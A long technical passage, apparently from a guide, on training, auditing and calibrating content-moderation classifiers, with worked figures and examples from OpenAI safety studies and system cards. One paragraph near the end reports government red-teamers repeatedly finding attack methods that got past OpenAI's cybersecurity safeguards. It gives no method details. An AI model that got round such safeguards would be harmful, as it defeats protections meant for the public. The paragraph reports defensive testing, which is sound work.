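The self-harm classifier was nearly useless until its training data included production traffic. The public examples were often short texts from places such as Twitter and Wikipedia, while OpenAI's traffic was much longer and often contained prompts with several worked examples. Public datasets also use their own definitions of harm. The experiment didn't test production data alone, so the synthetic examples may have contributed to the final score. But the synthetic and production additions were similar in size, so the number of examples can't explain why the production data helped so much more.

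Unlabelled traffic can help a team that has no production labels yet. Markov and colleagues added 100,000 unlabelled production texts to the training data and trained the classifier to rely on features that did not reveal whether a text was public or came from production. When only the public texts had labels, this raised the self-harm AUPRC from 0.063 to 0.281. Once labelled production data was available, it raised the score only from 0.621 to 0.632.

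### When synthetic examples help

The synthetic examples in the table were designed to correct a mistake in earlier versions of the classifier, which had called the phrase "black women" hateful. The team wrote sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap either with a group of people, which made a hateful sentence, or with an object such as "black blanket", which made a harmless one. A classifier can't label both correctly based on "black" or "selfish" alone, so it has to learn that the combination matters. The AUPRC for hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551, but it fell for extremely graphic violence, which is a reason to check every category after adding data meant for one.

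Synthetic text is also useful when a team has no examples. For self-harm, Markov and colleagues gave GPT-3 templates that specified the narrator, the writer's age, the type of text and a word to include, such as "camera". Some templates included an instruction not to use the phrase "self-harm", so that the classifier couldn't learn to look only for that phrase. People then labelled the results. For categories that stayed rare even after several rounds, the team used real violations as examples in the prompt and again had people label the output.

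OpenAI then generated twice as many synthetic texts as it had labelled training examples. This time it labelled a text as a violation if the prompt had asked for one. The classifier's performance got worse. A model asked for a message encouraging self-harm may write a sympathetic one instead, which then enters the training data with the wrong label. Markov and colleagues suspect that such labelling errors confused the classifier. They point out that many studies reporting benefits from synthetic data began with only a handful of labels, while OpenAI already had a large, good collection. Before using a new batch, a team can have an expert label 200 of the texts to see how often the prompt's label is wrong.

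### Finding wrong labels in the training data

Real examples have wrong labels too, and a classifier can memorize them. It may then repeat those labels when it scores its own training data, so this is a poor way to find mistakes. OpenAI avoids the problem by training on each half of the data and scoring the other half.

Suppose a labeller accidentally marks an output that recommends doubling a dose as permitted, and the output is in the first half of the training data. A model trained on that half might reproduce the mistake. A model trained on the second half, which has similar outputs with correct labels, scores the output at 0.93. This score conflicts with the label, so the procedure lists the output for checking. Suppose it lists 1,600 items and auditors check a random 200. If they find 70 wrong labels, the rate is 35%, above OpenAI's 30% limit, and labellers relabel all 1,600. If they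 find only 40, most of the conflicts are the classifier's mistakes, and the team leaves the other labels unchanged.

Qi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Next Generation Active Learning*, use a similar precaution with labels from language models. They compare each new label with the prediction the classifier made before training on that item, and halve the item's weight in training if the two disagree. This is sensible when the labels are doubtful, but it would be a mistake with expert labels, because those that contradict the classifier are often the most valuable. When an expert's label conflicts with the prediction, the item should get a second reading and keep its full weight.

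Filtering by agreement between models carries the same risk. *Xuanwu* (2026) describes a moderation model whose developers used other models to cross-check their training data and kept about 70,000 high-quality samples out of 840,000. This removes many bad labels with little effort. But if a policy contains an unusual exception, general-purpose models may reject the correct labels that depend on it, and the filter would remove the examples that teach the exception.

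None of these methods finds mistakes repeated throughout the collection. To find those, Markov and colleagues removed words from each training example until its score dropped below 0.8, to see what the classifier was reacting to. This shortened the average example from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were truly unsafe, but the rest showed that full stops were affecting scores and that the classifier had memorized some long passages. People trying to break the classifier also found that the "#" symbol raised hate scores, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. The team wrote new examples to correct such errors and changed the mixture of sources.

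### Human labels against model labels

Expert labels take a long time to collect. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at Meta. Policy staff first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. Expert reviewers then train for a couple of months before producing a few hundred labels a week, and each round of corrections adds several weeks. Going from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises labelling costs at least tenfold. At 300 labels a week, a batch of 2,000 would take nearly seven weeks.

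Language models can label the same batch in an afternoon. Hakimi and colleagues tested whether this makes active learning unnecessary, using German TikTok comments. Their active-learning runs began with 30 labels and added 50 in each of ten rounds. They compared these runs with random selection and with much larger sets of labels. The table gives results for one of the four small models they trained. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 score for hostile comments and the F1 score for other comments.

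| Training labels | Number | Cost | Macro-F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human, random selection | 530 | $44 | 0.677 |
| Human, least certain comments | 530 | $44 | 0.703 |
| Human, all available | 3,800 | $316 | 0.726 |
| GPT-5.2, same comments | 3,800 | $4 | 0.760 |
| GPT-5.2, whole collection | 24,774 | $28 | 0.771 |

On the one model where human labels did better, the full human set scored 0.740 and the largest GPT-5.2 set 0.718.

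Active learning did better than random selection in the table, but over the ten rounds none of the four selection methods reliably beat random sampling across models. Hakimi and colleagues started with very different material from OpenAI, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. They had used a language model to keep only comments about immigration, then sampled more of the likely hostile ones. About 22% of their test comments were hostile. Even a perfect selection method could raise that share less than fivefold, while OpenAI's raised the share of violations about twelvefold, from 3.4% to 40%. A company searching raw traffic for rare violations would start with material more like OpenAI's.

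Qi and colleagues replaced almost all human labelling with the combined answers of five small language models, using only 50 labelled examples to learn how much to trust each model. The combined labels were right for 95% of film reviews, 89% of news articles, 80% of questions and 78% of medical abstracts. Classifiers trained on them performed about as well as those trained on the original human labels. However, these standard tests use familiar categories, while a company's rule on tailored medical advice has exceptions that a model couldn't guess.

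Label quality can also vary a lot between rules. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) reports on automatic labelling for a video service. One model it tested found 89.6% of poor-quality videos, with 97.4% precision, but only 47.0% of sexually suggestive videos, with 91.8% precision. A classifier trained on those labels would receive more than half of the sexually suggestive videos as examples of permitted content.

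The TikTok study doesn't show that GPT-5.2 can replace a doctor or a policy specialist, because its human labels came from crowd workers and each training comment had only one. Experts are also needed to look for the kind of mistake the language models made in the study. Both models flagged comments about border control about 50 percentage points more often than people did, and buying more labels from the same models would only have repeated the error. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels also gave more than 90% confidence to 11% to 30% of their mistakes, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels. Such mistakes never appear among the items with scores near 0.5, so experts have to find them in the random and high-scoring selections.

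Google's advertising business uses experts more sparingly. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, report that their method reduces the data needed to fine-tune a language model by orders of magnitude. According to a summary of the same title by the blogger joejoe1313 (2025), a language model first labels a large collection of examples. A program then groups similar examples and finds where those labelled as violations overlap with those labelled as permitted. Experts label only these confusing cases, and the team retrains the model. The team repeats this process, using kappa to track agreement with the experts. The method should be very good at refining the boundary the model already draws between violations and permitted examples. It is less likely to find a kind of violation that the model always labels as permitted, because there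 would be no overlap.

### When the policy changes

A policy change can make correct labels wrong, and the kind of change determines which labels are affected. A new exception can turn a violation into a permitted output but not the reverse, so experts only need to recheck the violations. A broader ban affects only the outputs labelled as permitted. If the company rewrites a definition, both kinds of label may be out of date.

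Lu and colleagues simulated a policy change of the first kind at Xiaohongshu. They added four exemptions that moved qualifying posts to a lower risk level. One covered factual posts about a specific person that didn't generalize to men or women as a group. To find affected cases in their library, the researchers propose searching for posts similar to a batch of typical ones and running a keyword search for the people or subjects in the revised rule. Moderators then read the results, correct the labels and written reasons, and keep a versioned record of their changes.

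The same procedure works for a classifier's training data. Suppose the company starts to permit interpretations of symptoms, and its training data contains 6,000 violations of the advice clause with no record of the level of advice. A search might return 2,500 candidates, of which experts relabel 1,400. They should also read a random 200 of the 3,500 that the search left out. If six of those need changing, about 105 stale labels remain, which may be acceptable for training. If 60 of the 200 needed changing, the search would have missed too much.

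Experts should relabel the test set first, because the old labels would count some correct applications of the new policy as errors. They should then relabel the training examples closest to the changed boundary. If there is no time to relabel some affected examples, leaving them out is usually better than training on labels that contradict the new ones. The team should still store the old labels with their policy version, since it may have to explain an earlier decision or reverse the change.

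Retraining can also cause new errors on cases that the policy change should not affect. To catch these, the team can divide its fixed test set into cases whose correct answer changed and cases whose answer stayed the same. Suppose the old classifier was right on 920 of 1,000 unchanged cases and the new one is right on 925. That gain of five could be the result of 45 corrected mistakes and 40 new ones. Experts should read those 40. If 25 of them are outputs that recommend a dose, the classifier has learned the new permission too broadly, and it needs more examples that contrast an interpretation with a recommendation.

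The fixed set has to stay the same for a fair comparison between versions, but it gradually stops resembling current traffic, so each round also needs a fresh random sample. Mistakes that caused serious trouble belong in the fixed set permanently, and the team has to keep close copies of them out of the training data.

### Correcting a classifier that reads the policy

Suppose a classifier that reads the usage policy wrongly flags 60 outputs that restate blood test results in plain English, and experts find the errors. They can correct the policy text, give the classifier examples or fine-tune it.

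Changing the policy text takes the least work and is the easiest to undo. It works when a single reason explains the errors. For example, the experts might extend the exception for explaining a doctor's conclusions to include test results, then run the golden-set cycle again. If the policy already covers the misclassified outputs, further edits will probably make it longer without fixing the errors.

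Examples are better when people can recognize a kind of violation but have trouble defining it. The prompt has room for only a few, so some systems search a collection of past decisions for those most similar to each new item. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to enforce rules against new kinds of violation within days. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a language model relevant material found by a search.) A system can also flag an item based on similarity alone, as with Xiaohongshu's case library. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (2025) describes a system that needs only a few starting examples and can respond to a new trend within a day, whereas updating a classifier takes five days on average. On three trends, it found more than 95% of the relevant items, while the existing classifier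 found less than 3%. Examples are therefore a good stopgap until the classifier is next retrained.

A collection of examples needs to be kept balanced and varied as it grows. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, increasing the library from 1,000 to 40,000 cases raised macro-F1 from 64.0% to 83.8%. But at the full size, it fell to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and to 69.5% when three-quarters of the cases had near-duplicates. The experts' work would therefore be better used by adding a handful of varied blood test outputs, along with some similar outputs that do break the rule, than by adding all 60. Xiaohongshu also checks the labels of new cases from live traffic, and adds a batch to the library only if moderators agree with at least 95% of a sample of its labels.

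Fine-tuning is worth the trouble when the errors are varied and keep returning. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. The model reads the policy and the content, writes several answers with its reasoning, and earns a reward for each verdict that matches the expert's label. Training then compares each reward R with the average for that item:

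advantage = (R − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If three of four answers match the expert and score 1, and the fourth scores 0, the average is 0.75. The correct answers get an advantage of about 0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73, so the model becomes less likely to reason as it did in the wrong answer. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the verdict from that item.

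That helps explain why the method needed so little data. On three moderation tasks at Meta, it often did as well with a few hundred examples as ordinary fine-tuning did with tens of thousands. In one task, Liu and colleagues ran the untrained model six times on each of 677 examples and found 61 on which its verdicts varied. Training on those 61 alone gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set.

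A team can find examples with mixed verdicts without labels, so it could do this first and send only those examples to experts. The experts would then miss the items that the model gets wrong every time. These items contributed little to training at Meta, but experts should still read some of them, because a model that is consistently wrong may be following policy wording that doesn't match what its writers intended.

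Rewarding only the final verdict shrank the model's explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and eventually the model wrote almost nothing before its answer. Liu and colleagues added rewards for length and for reasoning that correctly applied the policy's criteria, as judged by another model or by people. With one 8-billion-parameter model, F1 on a task rose from 0.49 to 0.61, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. An expert's written reasons would be a natural source for those criteria. However, models trained in two stages, first on labelled examples and then by reinforcement learning, tended to produce plausible explanations that supported the right label but weren't grounded in the policy.

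Fine-tuning on one version of a policy can also make a model worse at following the next version. The training data should therefore include contradictory policies, as CoPE's did, and the team should repeat the changed-policy test after each fine-tuning.

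## Setting thresholds and estimating how often outputs break the policy

Suppose a chatbot produces a million outputs and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, break a rule. The retrained classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 900 violations, but it also flags 1% of the 999,000 permitted outputs, which is 9,990. That makes 10,890 flags:

precision = 900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

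Eleven out of every twelve outputs the classifier flags are permitted, because permitted outputs outnumber violations by 999 to one. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The problem is easy to miss on a test set. If half of the test examples broke the rule, 99% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

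### What a higher threshold changes

The table shows what might happen to the million outputs at four thresholds. The recall and false positive rates are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Violations flagged | Permitted outputs flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 98% | 5% | 980 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
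| 0.8 | 70% | 0.1% | 700 | 999 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 0.01% | 400 | 100 | 80% |

A team can choose between thresholds by comparing the flags that each step down adds. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 adds 1,199 flags, of which 300 are violations, or one in four. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 adds 9,191 flags but only 200 violations, or one in 46. Lowering it again to 0.3 adds 40,040 flags and 80 violations, or one in 500. If a reviewer needs two minutes per output, finding each extra violation takes eight minutes at the first step, an hour and a half at the second and nearly 17 hours at the third.

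Whether that is worth it depends on the cost of each kind of error. If p is the probability that an output breaks the rule, acting on it makes sense when the expected cost of letting it through is higher than the expected cost of a false alarm:

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If a miss is 20 times as costly as a false alarm, the company should act whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%.

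A classifier's score is often a poor estimate of p. In the table, outputs that score between 0.5 and 0.8 break the rule only 2% of the time. The team therefore has to label some outputs in each score range to measure how often they break the rule in its own traffic. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) calls the relationship between score and probability the calibration curve. This curve changes with the traffic. If violations became half as common, the precision at a threshold of 0.5 would fall from 8% to 4%.

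### A threshold for each action

A company can also set several thresholds and do something different at each. For a rule against harassment, it might block every output that scores above 0.95, which would stop 400 violations and 100 permitted outputs. It could send the 1,199 outputs between 0.8 and 0.95 to reviewers, who would need about 40 hours to read them. It could log the 9,191 outputs between 0.5 and 0.8 without acting on them, then check whether the same accounts keep appearing.

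For instructions on building a bomb, the company might instead block everything above 0.5 and accept nearly 10,000 wrongly blocked outputs.

Developers can also set a lower threshold when false alarms do less harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the text and runs a separate check, then either blocks the response or carries on. Most false alarms therefore cause only a short wait. In cybersecurity, the safeguards on the largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this gets in the way of legitimate users, and lets them retry a prompt on a less capable model. Wrongly suspending an account does more harm, so accounts that reach a risk threshold may first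 go through a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one.

### Why the flagged share is not the violation rate

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 1.089% of outputs, nearly eleven times the true violation rate of 0.1%. At 0.95, it flags 0.05%, half the true rate. If a company published the flagged share as its violation rate, it could cut the figure by 95% just by raising the threshold.

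The flagged share consists of the violations that the classifier catches and the permitted outputs that it wrongly flags. If v is the violation rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

flagged share = r × v + f × (1 − v) = f + v × (r − f)

Solving for v gives the correction:

v = (flagged share − f) / (r − f) = (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that act as judges.

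The correction recovers the true rate exactly, but only because the example supplies the exact error rates. If the false positive rate were really 0.9%, the same flagged share would imply a different answer:

v = (1.089% − 0.9%) / (90% − 0.9%) ≈ 0.21%

That is twice as many violations. With a false positive rate of 1.1%, the corrected rate would be about −0.01%, which is impossible. The formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in one of them can be larger than the difference between them. Experts would have to label about 38,000 permitted outputs to measure a false positive rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point, and even then the corrected rate could be anywhere between zero and 0.21%.

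Corrected rates are sometimes negative in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a language model that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, one of the error rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Low recall causes a different problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when r − f is small. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated judge that found only about a fifth of the kinds of failure in a company's AI agents. If such a judge flags 10% of responses, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the false positive rate. These figures are only illustrative, because the paper measured recall over kinds of failure, not individual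 responses. But if the judge flags almost no responses, the true rate could be almost anything.

A strict threshold makes the estimate less sensitive to the false positive rate but more sensitive to recall. At a threshold of 0.95, lowering the false positive rate from 0.01% to 0.009% raises the corrected rate only from 0.100% to 0.103%. If recall were 30% instead of 40%, the corrected rate would be 0.13%. Error rates measured on one chatbot's outputs apply to its successor's outputs only if the classifier makes the same mistakes on both.

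*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles this. A language model labels a daily sample of posts. Pinterest normally reports the result uncorrected, but applies the correction once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured violation rate. In the example above, the false positive rate is 92% of the measured rate. For a rule that 0.1% of posts break, even a false positive rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the measured rate, so the team writes its prompts mainly to avoid false positives. The team does not trust a sudden rise in the measured rate until the model has labelled the same posts again and specialists have checked the ones that affect the estimate most.

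Whichever method a company uses, it should publish a range with the corrected rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for that rate and a way to narrow the interval by choosing which examples to label.

### How many labels a rare violation needs

If experts label a random sample of outputs, the share they mark as violations estimates the violation rate directly, and the classifier's errors don't affect it. But the sample must be large when violations are rare. If the true rate is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no violations. If experts find none in n outputs, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, so 3,000 outputs with no violations only show that the rate is probably below 0.1%.

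Dobi and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the margin of error at 95% confidence, which is about 1.96 × √(v/n) when violations are rare. If d is the margin as a share of the rate itself, the number of labels is

n ≈ 1.96² / (d² × v)

| Margin of error | Violations the sample should contain | Labels if the rate is 1% | Labels if it is 0.1% | Labels if it is 0.01% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ±50% of the rate | 15 | 1,500 | 15,000 | 150,000 |
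| ±20% | 96 | 9,600 | 96,000 | 960,000 |
| ±10% | 384 | 38,000 | 384,000 | 3.8 million |

Precision depends on how many violations the sample contains, so a rule that is broken a tenth as often needs ten times as many labels for the same precision. With a 20% margin, an estimate of 0.1% would mean that the true rate is probably between 0.08% and 0.12%. Reaching that margin requires 96,000 labels, which would take a team of experts more than six years at 300 outputs a week.

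Measuring recall is even harder, as *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains. In the example, 100 missed violations are scattered among 989,110 unflagged outputs, so experts would have to read about 99,000 outputs to find ten violations.

### Sampling more heavily from high scores

The classifier can reduce experts' labelling work by flagging outputs that are likely to break the policy. Experts label a larger share of the flagged outputs than of the unflagged ones, then weight each label by the number of outputs it represents.

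For a 20% margin, the best split in the example is about 3,700 flagged outputs and 12,400 unflagged ones. Each flagged output in the sample stands for about 2.9 outputs in the traffic, and each unflagged one stands for about 80. Say the experts find 306 violations among the flagged outputs and one among the others:

estimated violations = 306 × 2.94 + 1 × 80 ≈ 980, or 0.098% of the million

The sample takes 16,100 labels instead of 96,000. Without the weights, it would give a rate of 1.9%. The estimate's main weakness is that it relies on a single violation among the unflagged outputs. If the experts had found three, the estimate would rise to 0.114%, and if they had found none, it would fall to 0.09%.

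Pinterest uses a more gradual version, in which a post's chance of entering the daily sample rises with its views and its risk score. Even posts with the lowest scores have some chance of selection. Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to violating posts, because a post that nobody sees does little harm. Dobi and colleagues report that, across three policy areas, using the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

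Favouring high-scoring posts too strongly when sampling makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues sampled posts according to their views multiplied by their risk score raised to some power. Raising the power from 0, which ignores the score, to 1 narrowed the range of the estimates by 46%. But a power of 4 made the range 2.9 times as wide as a power of 1 did, because the sample then contained very few low-scoring posts, each with a very large weight. Making the risk score less accurate widened the range by up to 63%, but the estimates stayed correct on average.

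Even with this saving, Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day for each policy area. At that volume, it can typically detect a change of about 5% to 6.5% in the violation rate from one week to the next. Only a language model can affordably produce that many labels, which brings back the problem of false positives. Pinterest therefore sends a random part of each sample to people and uses their labels to track the model's error rates.

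### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts with expert labels on a random sample, then uses the classifier's verdicts on all the traffic to adjust for an unlucky draw. Imagine that experts label 20,000 random outputs and find 22 violations, or 0.110%. The classifier flags 1.150% of the sample but only 1.089% of the full million, so the sample probably contains slightly too many violations. The method lowers the experts' figure a little:

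estimate = expert rate + λ × (flagged share of all outputs − flagged share of the sample)

= 0.110% + 0.08 × (1.089% − 1.150%) ≈ 0.105%

The number λ sets how much weight the classifier's verdicts get. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that for any fixed λ the estimate is right on average, even if the classifier is biased. But a bad choice of λ gives the estimate a high variance. With λ = 1, the estimate here would be 0.049%, and its variance would be ten times that of an estimate from the expert labels alone.

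The best value in this example, about 0.08, saves only about 7% of the labels. With plenty of unlabelled outputs, the saving is roughly the square of the correlation between the verdicts and the expert labels. That correlation is only 0.27 here because most of the flags are wrong. A classifier with 90% recall and 80% precision would have a correlation of 0.85 and save 72%, reducing the 96,000 labels to about 27,000. If a slow policy-reading classifier performs that well, running it on a large random sample may be worthwhile even if it is too expensive to run on all the traffic.

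With few labels, the method can do worse than the experts' labels alone, because the team also has to estimate λ from them. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for data that follow a bell curve, the correlation must be at least 1/√(n − 2) to avoid this, where n is the number of labels. With 50 labels, that is 0.14. Data on rare violations are far from a bell curve, and at a rate of 0.1% a sample of 50 would usually contain no violations.

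Treating the classifier's verdicts as if they were expert labels is a serious mistake. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tested this on several real tasks, and the confidence intervals missed the true value every time. Teams that make the same mistake when planning a study will collect too few expert labels, according to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which gives formulas for the number they need.

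### OpenAI's study of sensitive conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI published unusually detailed figures on rare events after updating GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model. The update concerned conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, conversations about suicide and self-harm, and conversations in which the user seems to rely on ChatGPT emotionally at the expense of real relationships. For each type, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to desired and undesired responses and had outside mental health experts review its definitions and policies.

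More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part, from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal responses, while others analysed the model's answers, rated their safety or advised on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations, comparing the new model with earlier ones.

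| | Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Responses in the expert comparison | 677 | 630 | 507 |
| Reduction in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, according to experts | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated compliance score, GPT-5 in August | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated compliance score, GPT-5 in October | 92% | 91% | 97% |
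| Estimated reduction in non-compliant responses in real traffic since August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Weekly users whose conversations show signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages that show signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |

The model improved in both the expert review and the automated tests, but the sizes of the improvements aren't comparable because the experts compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5. In the first category, the automated scores imply that non-compliant responses fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The estimated reduction in real traffic over the same period is 65%.

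The experts also disagreed with each other about whether a response was desirable, with agreement ranging from 71% to 77%. OpenAI describes this level of agreement as fair. The figures appear to be plain percentages, not corrected for chance. Because the experts disagree, there is a limit to how closely any automated grader can match them as a group.

The last two rows describe what users write, so they are not violation rates. A violation rate would be the share of messages that show signs multiplied by the share of replies to them that break the policy. If 0.01% of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania and 10% of the replies to them broke the policy, one reply in 100,000 would break the policy. OpenAI gives the first share but only the reduction in the second.

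The estimates of what users write are also sensitive to small detection errors. If the true rate is 0.01%, a detector that wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000 would roughly double the estimate. OpenAI calls the figures its current best estimates and warns that they may change materially as its definitions and methods develop.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a follow-up from May, dealt with danger that only becomes clear over time. It introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations. A model writes them only in rare, high-risk situations, and the company keeps them for a limited time. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. Within a single long conversation,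 the updates improved safe responses by 50% and 16% respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the scores before and after, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

The company also rated the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a false note could make ChatGPT too cautious in a harmless conversation.

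### Why hard tests don't give rates in ordinary use

The compliance scores in the October study come from deliberately difficult tests. OpenAI explains in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it built the tests around cases its existing models were handling badly, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. An August score of 27% therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT was mishandling 73% of conversations about mental health.

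This way of choosing cases can also exaggerate an improvement. Two models might each fail in 1% of conversations, but in different ones. On a test made entirely of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second might score 99%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI's tests are probably less extreme, and the estimates from real traffic also show a large improvement. Still, some of the increase from 27% to 92% may come from the choice of cases.

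OpenAI now replays real conversations before a release to estimate how often a new model's outputs will break the policy in ordinary use. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the method. The company takes recent conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve models, strips out identifying details, and replaces the old model's last response with one from the new model. An automated grader then labels the new responses. After release, the same grader labels real traffic so the company can check its forecast.

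Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this on about 1.3 million conversations. They checked whether each method had predicted the direction of change for kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Replaying conversations gave the right direction in 12 of 13 cases, while the deliberately hard tests gave it in seven, which is about chance.

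The forecasts of the rates were weaker. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, but the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses when the real figure was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, the method did no better on average than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. It also can't measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so very rare and severe failures still need hard tests.

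The forecast rates are far lower than the failure rates on hard tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs comply with its harassment policy, so about 47 in 100,000 break it. On the hard tests of October 2025, GPT-5 failed 29% of cases involving threatening harassment, a rate about 600 times as high. The models and categories differ, but most of the gap must come from the choice of prompts.

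By July 2026, the forecast for harassment was 8.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol. This can't be compared with the earlier figure, which was about five times as high, because the simulation had changed significantly since then. Both figures describe what the model writes before any screening, so users should see fewer violations than these.

The same forecasts include a rate of disallowed responses, which the October study lacked. OpenAI expects disallowed responses on mental health to fall from about 0.03% with GPT-5.5 to 0.02% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Oddly, both figures are higher than the 0.01% of *messages* that showed signs of psychosis or mania in 2025. The newer category may be broader, since the company's mental health tests also cover isolated delusions. The users and methods also differ.

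False positives could account for some of the difference. The forecasts rely on a language model grader's verdicts without correcting for its errors, and OpenAI admits that its labels may lack precision for rare behaviour. If the grader wrongly flagged five harmless responses in every 100,000, they would make up more than half of the 8.6 per 100,000 reported for harassment. Checking the forecast against real traffic wouldn't reveal these errors, because the same grader would make the same mistakes there.

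OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeats the warning that hard tests don't represent average traffic, and adds that its results for users under 18 don't estimate how often such failures occur in typical use.

### How accurate deployed classifiers are

Most published figures on the classifiers that companies run measure recall. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports how much high-risk biology and cybersecurity material its two-stage screen catches. Subject specialists and employees validated the test examples, which were a mix of borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from the company's investigators and synthetic examples.

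| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Outputs | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The card doesn't give the precision or false positive rate for these figures, so the precision could be very low or very high. If one biology output in 10,000 were high-risk, a recall of 89.7% would mean a precision below 1% at a false positive rate of 1%, but 90% at a false positive rate of 0.001%.

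Recall on a fixed set of examples is also a poor measure of how well screening works against people who adapt to it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, attacked the same safeguards with inside information that ordinary attackers lack. In every round, it found methods that worked across many forbidden cybersecurity requests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the methods it received, but the institute expected to find more.

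OpenAI has published more detail for images in its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which describes a test with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. But the grader was a model rather than an expert. It judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI treated the consensus as the correct label.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the policy | 685 | 464 |
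| Caught by the check on the image | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the check on the image or the prompt | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Recall is much lower in thinking mode, but forbidden images get through about as often. This is because the model turns many bad requests into harmless images, which leaves fewer violations to catch. Recall may be lower because the remaining violations are harder to recognize. A team that compared only recall would conclude that thinking mode was less safe.

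By September, the main new image model showed users an unsafe image for 1.09% of these hard prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) notes that the difference is not statistically significant and that the automated labels may contain errors. It describes the precision and recall of the screening for biological risks as comparable to those of similar systems for text, but gives no numbers.

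Measuring precision would take little work. In the example of a million outputs, experts could measure the 8% precision to within about three percentage points by labelling 400 randomly chosen flags.

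## How ambiguous wording limits what can be measured

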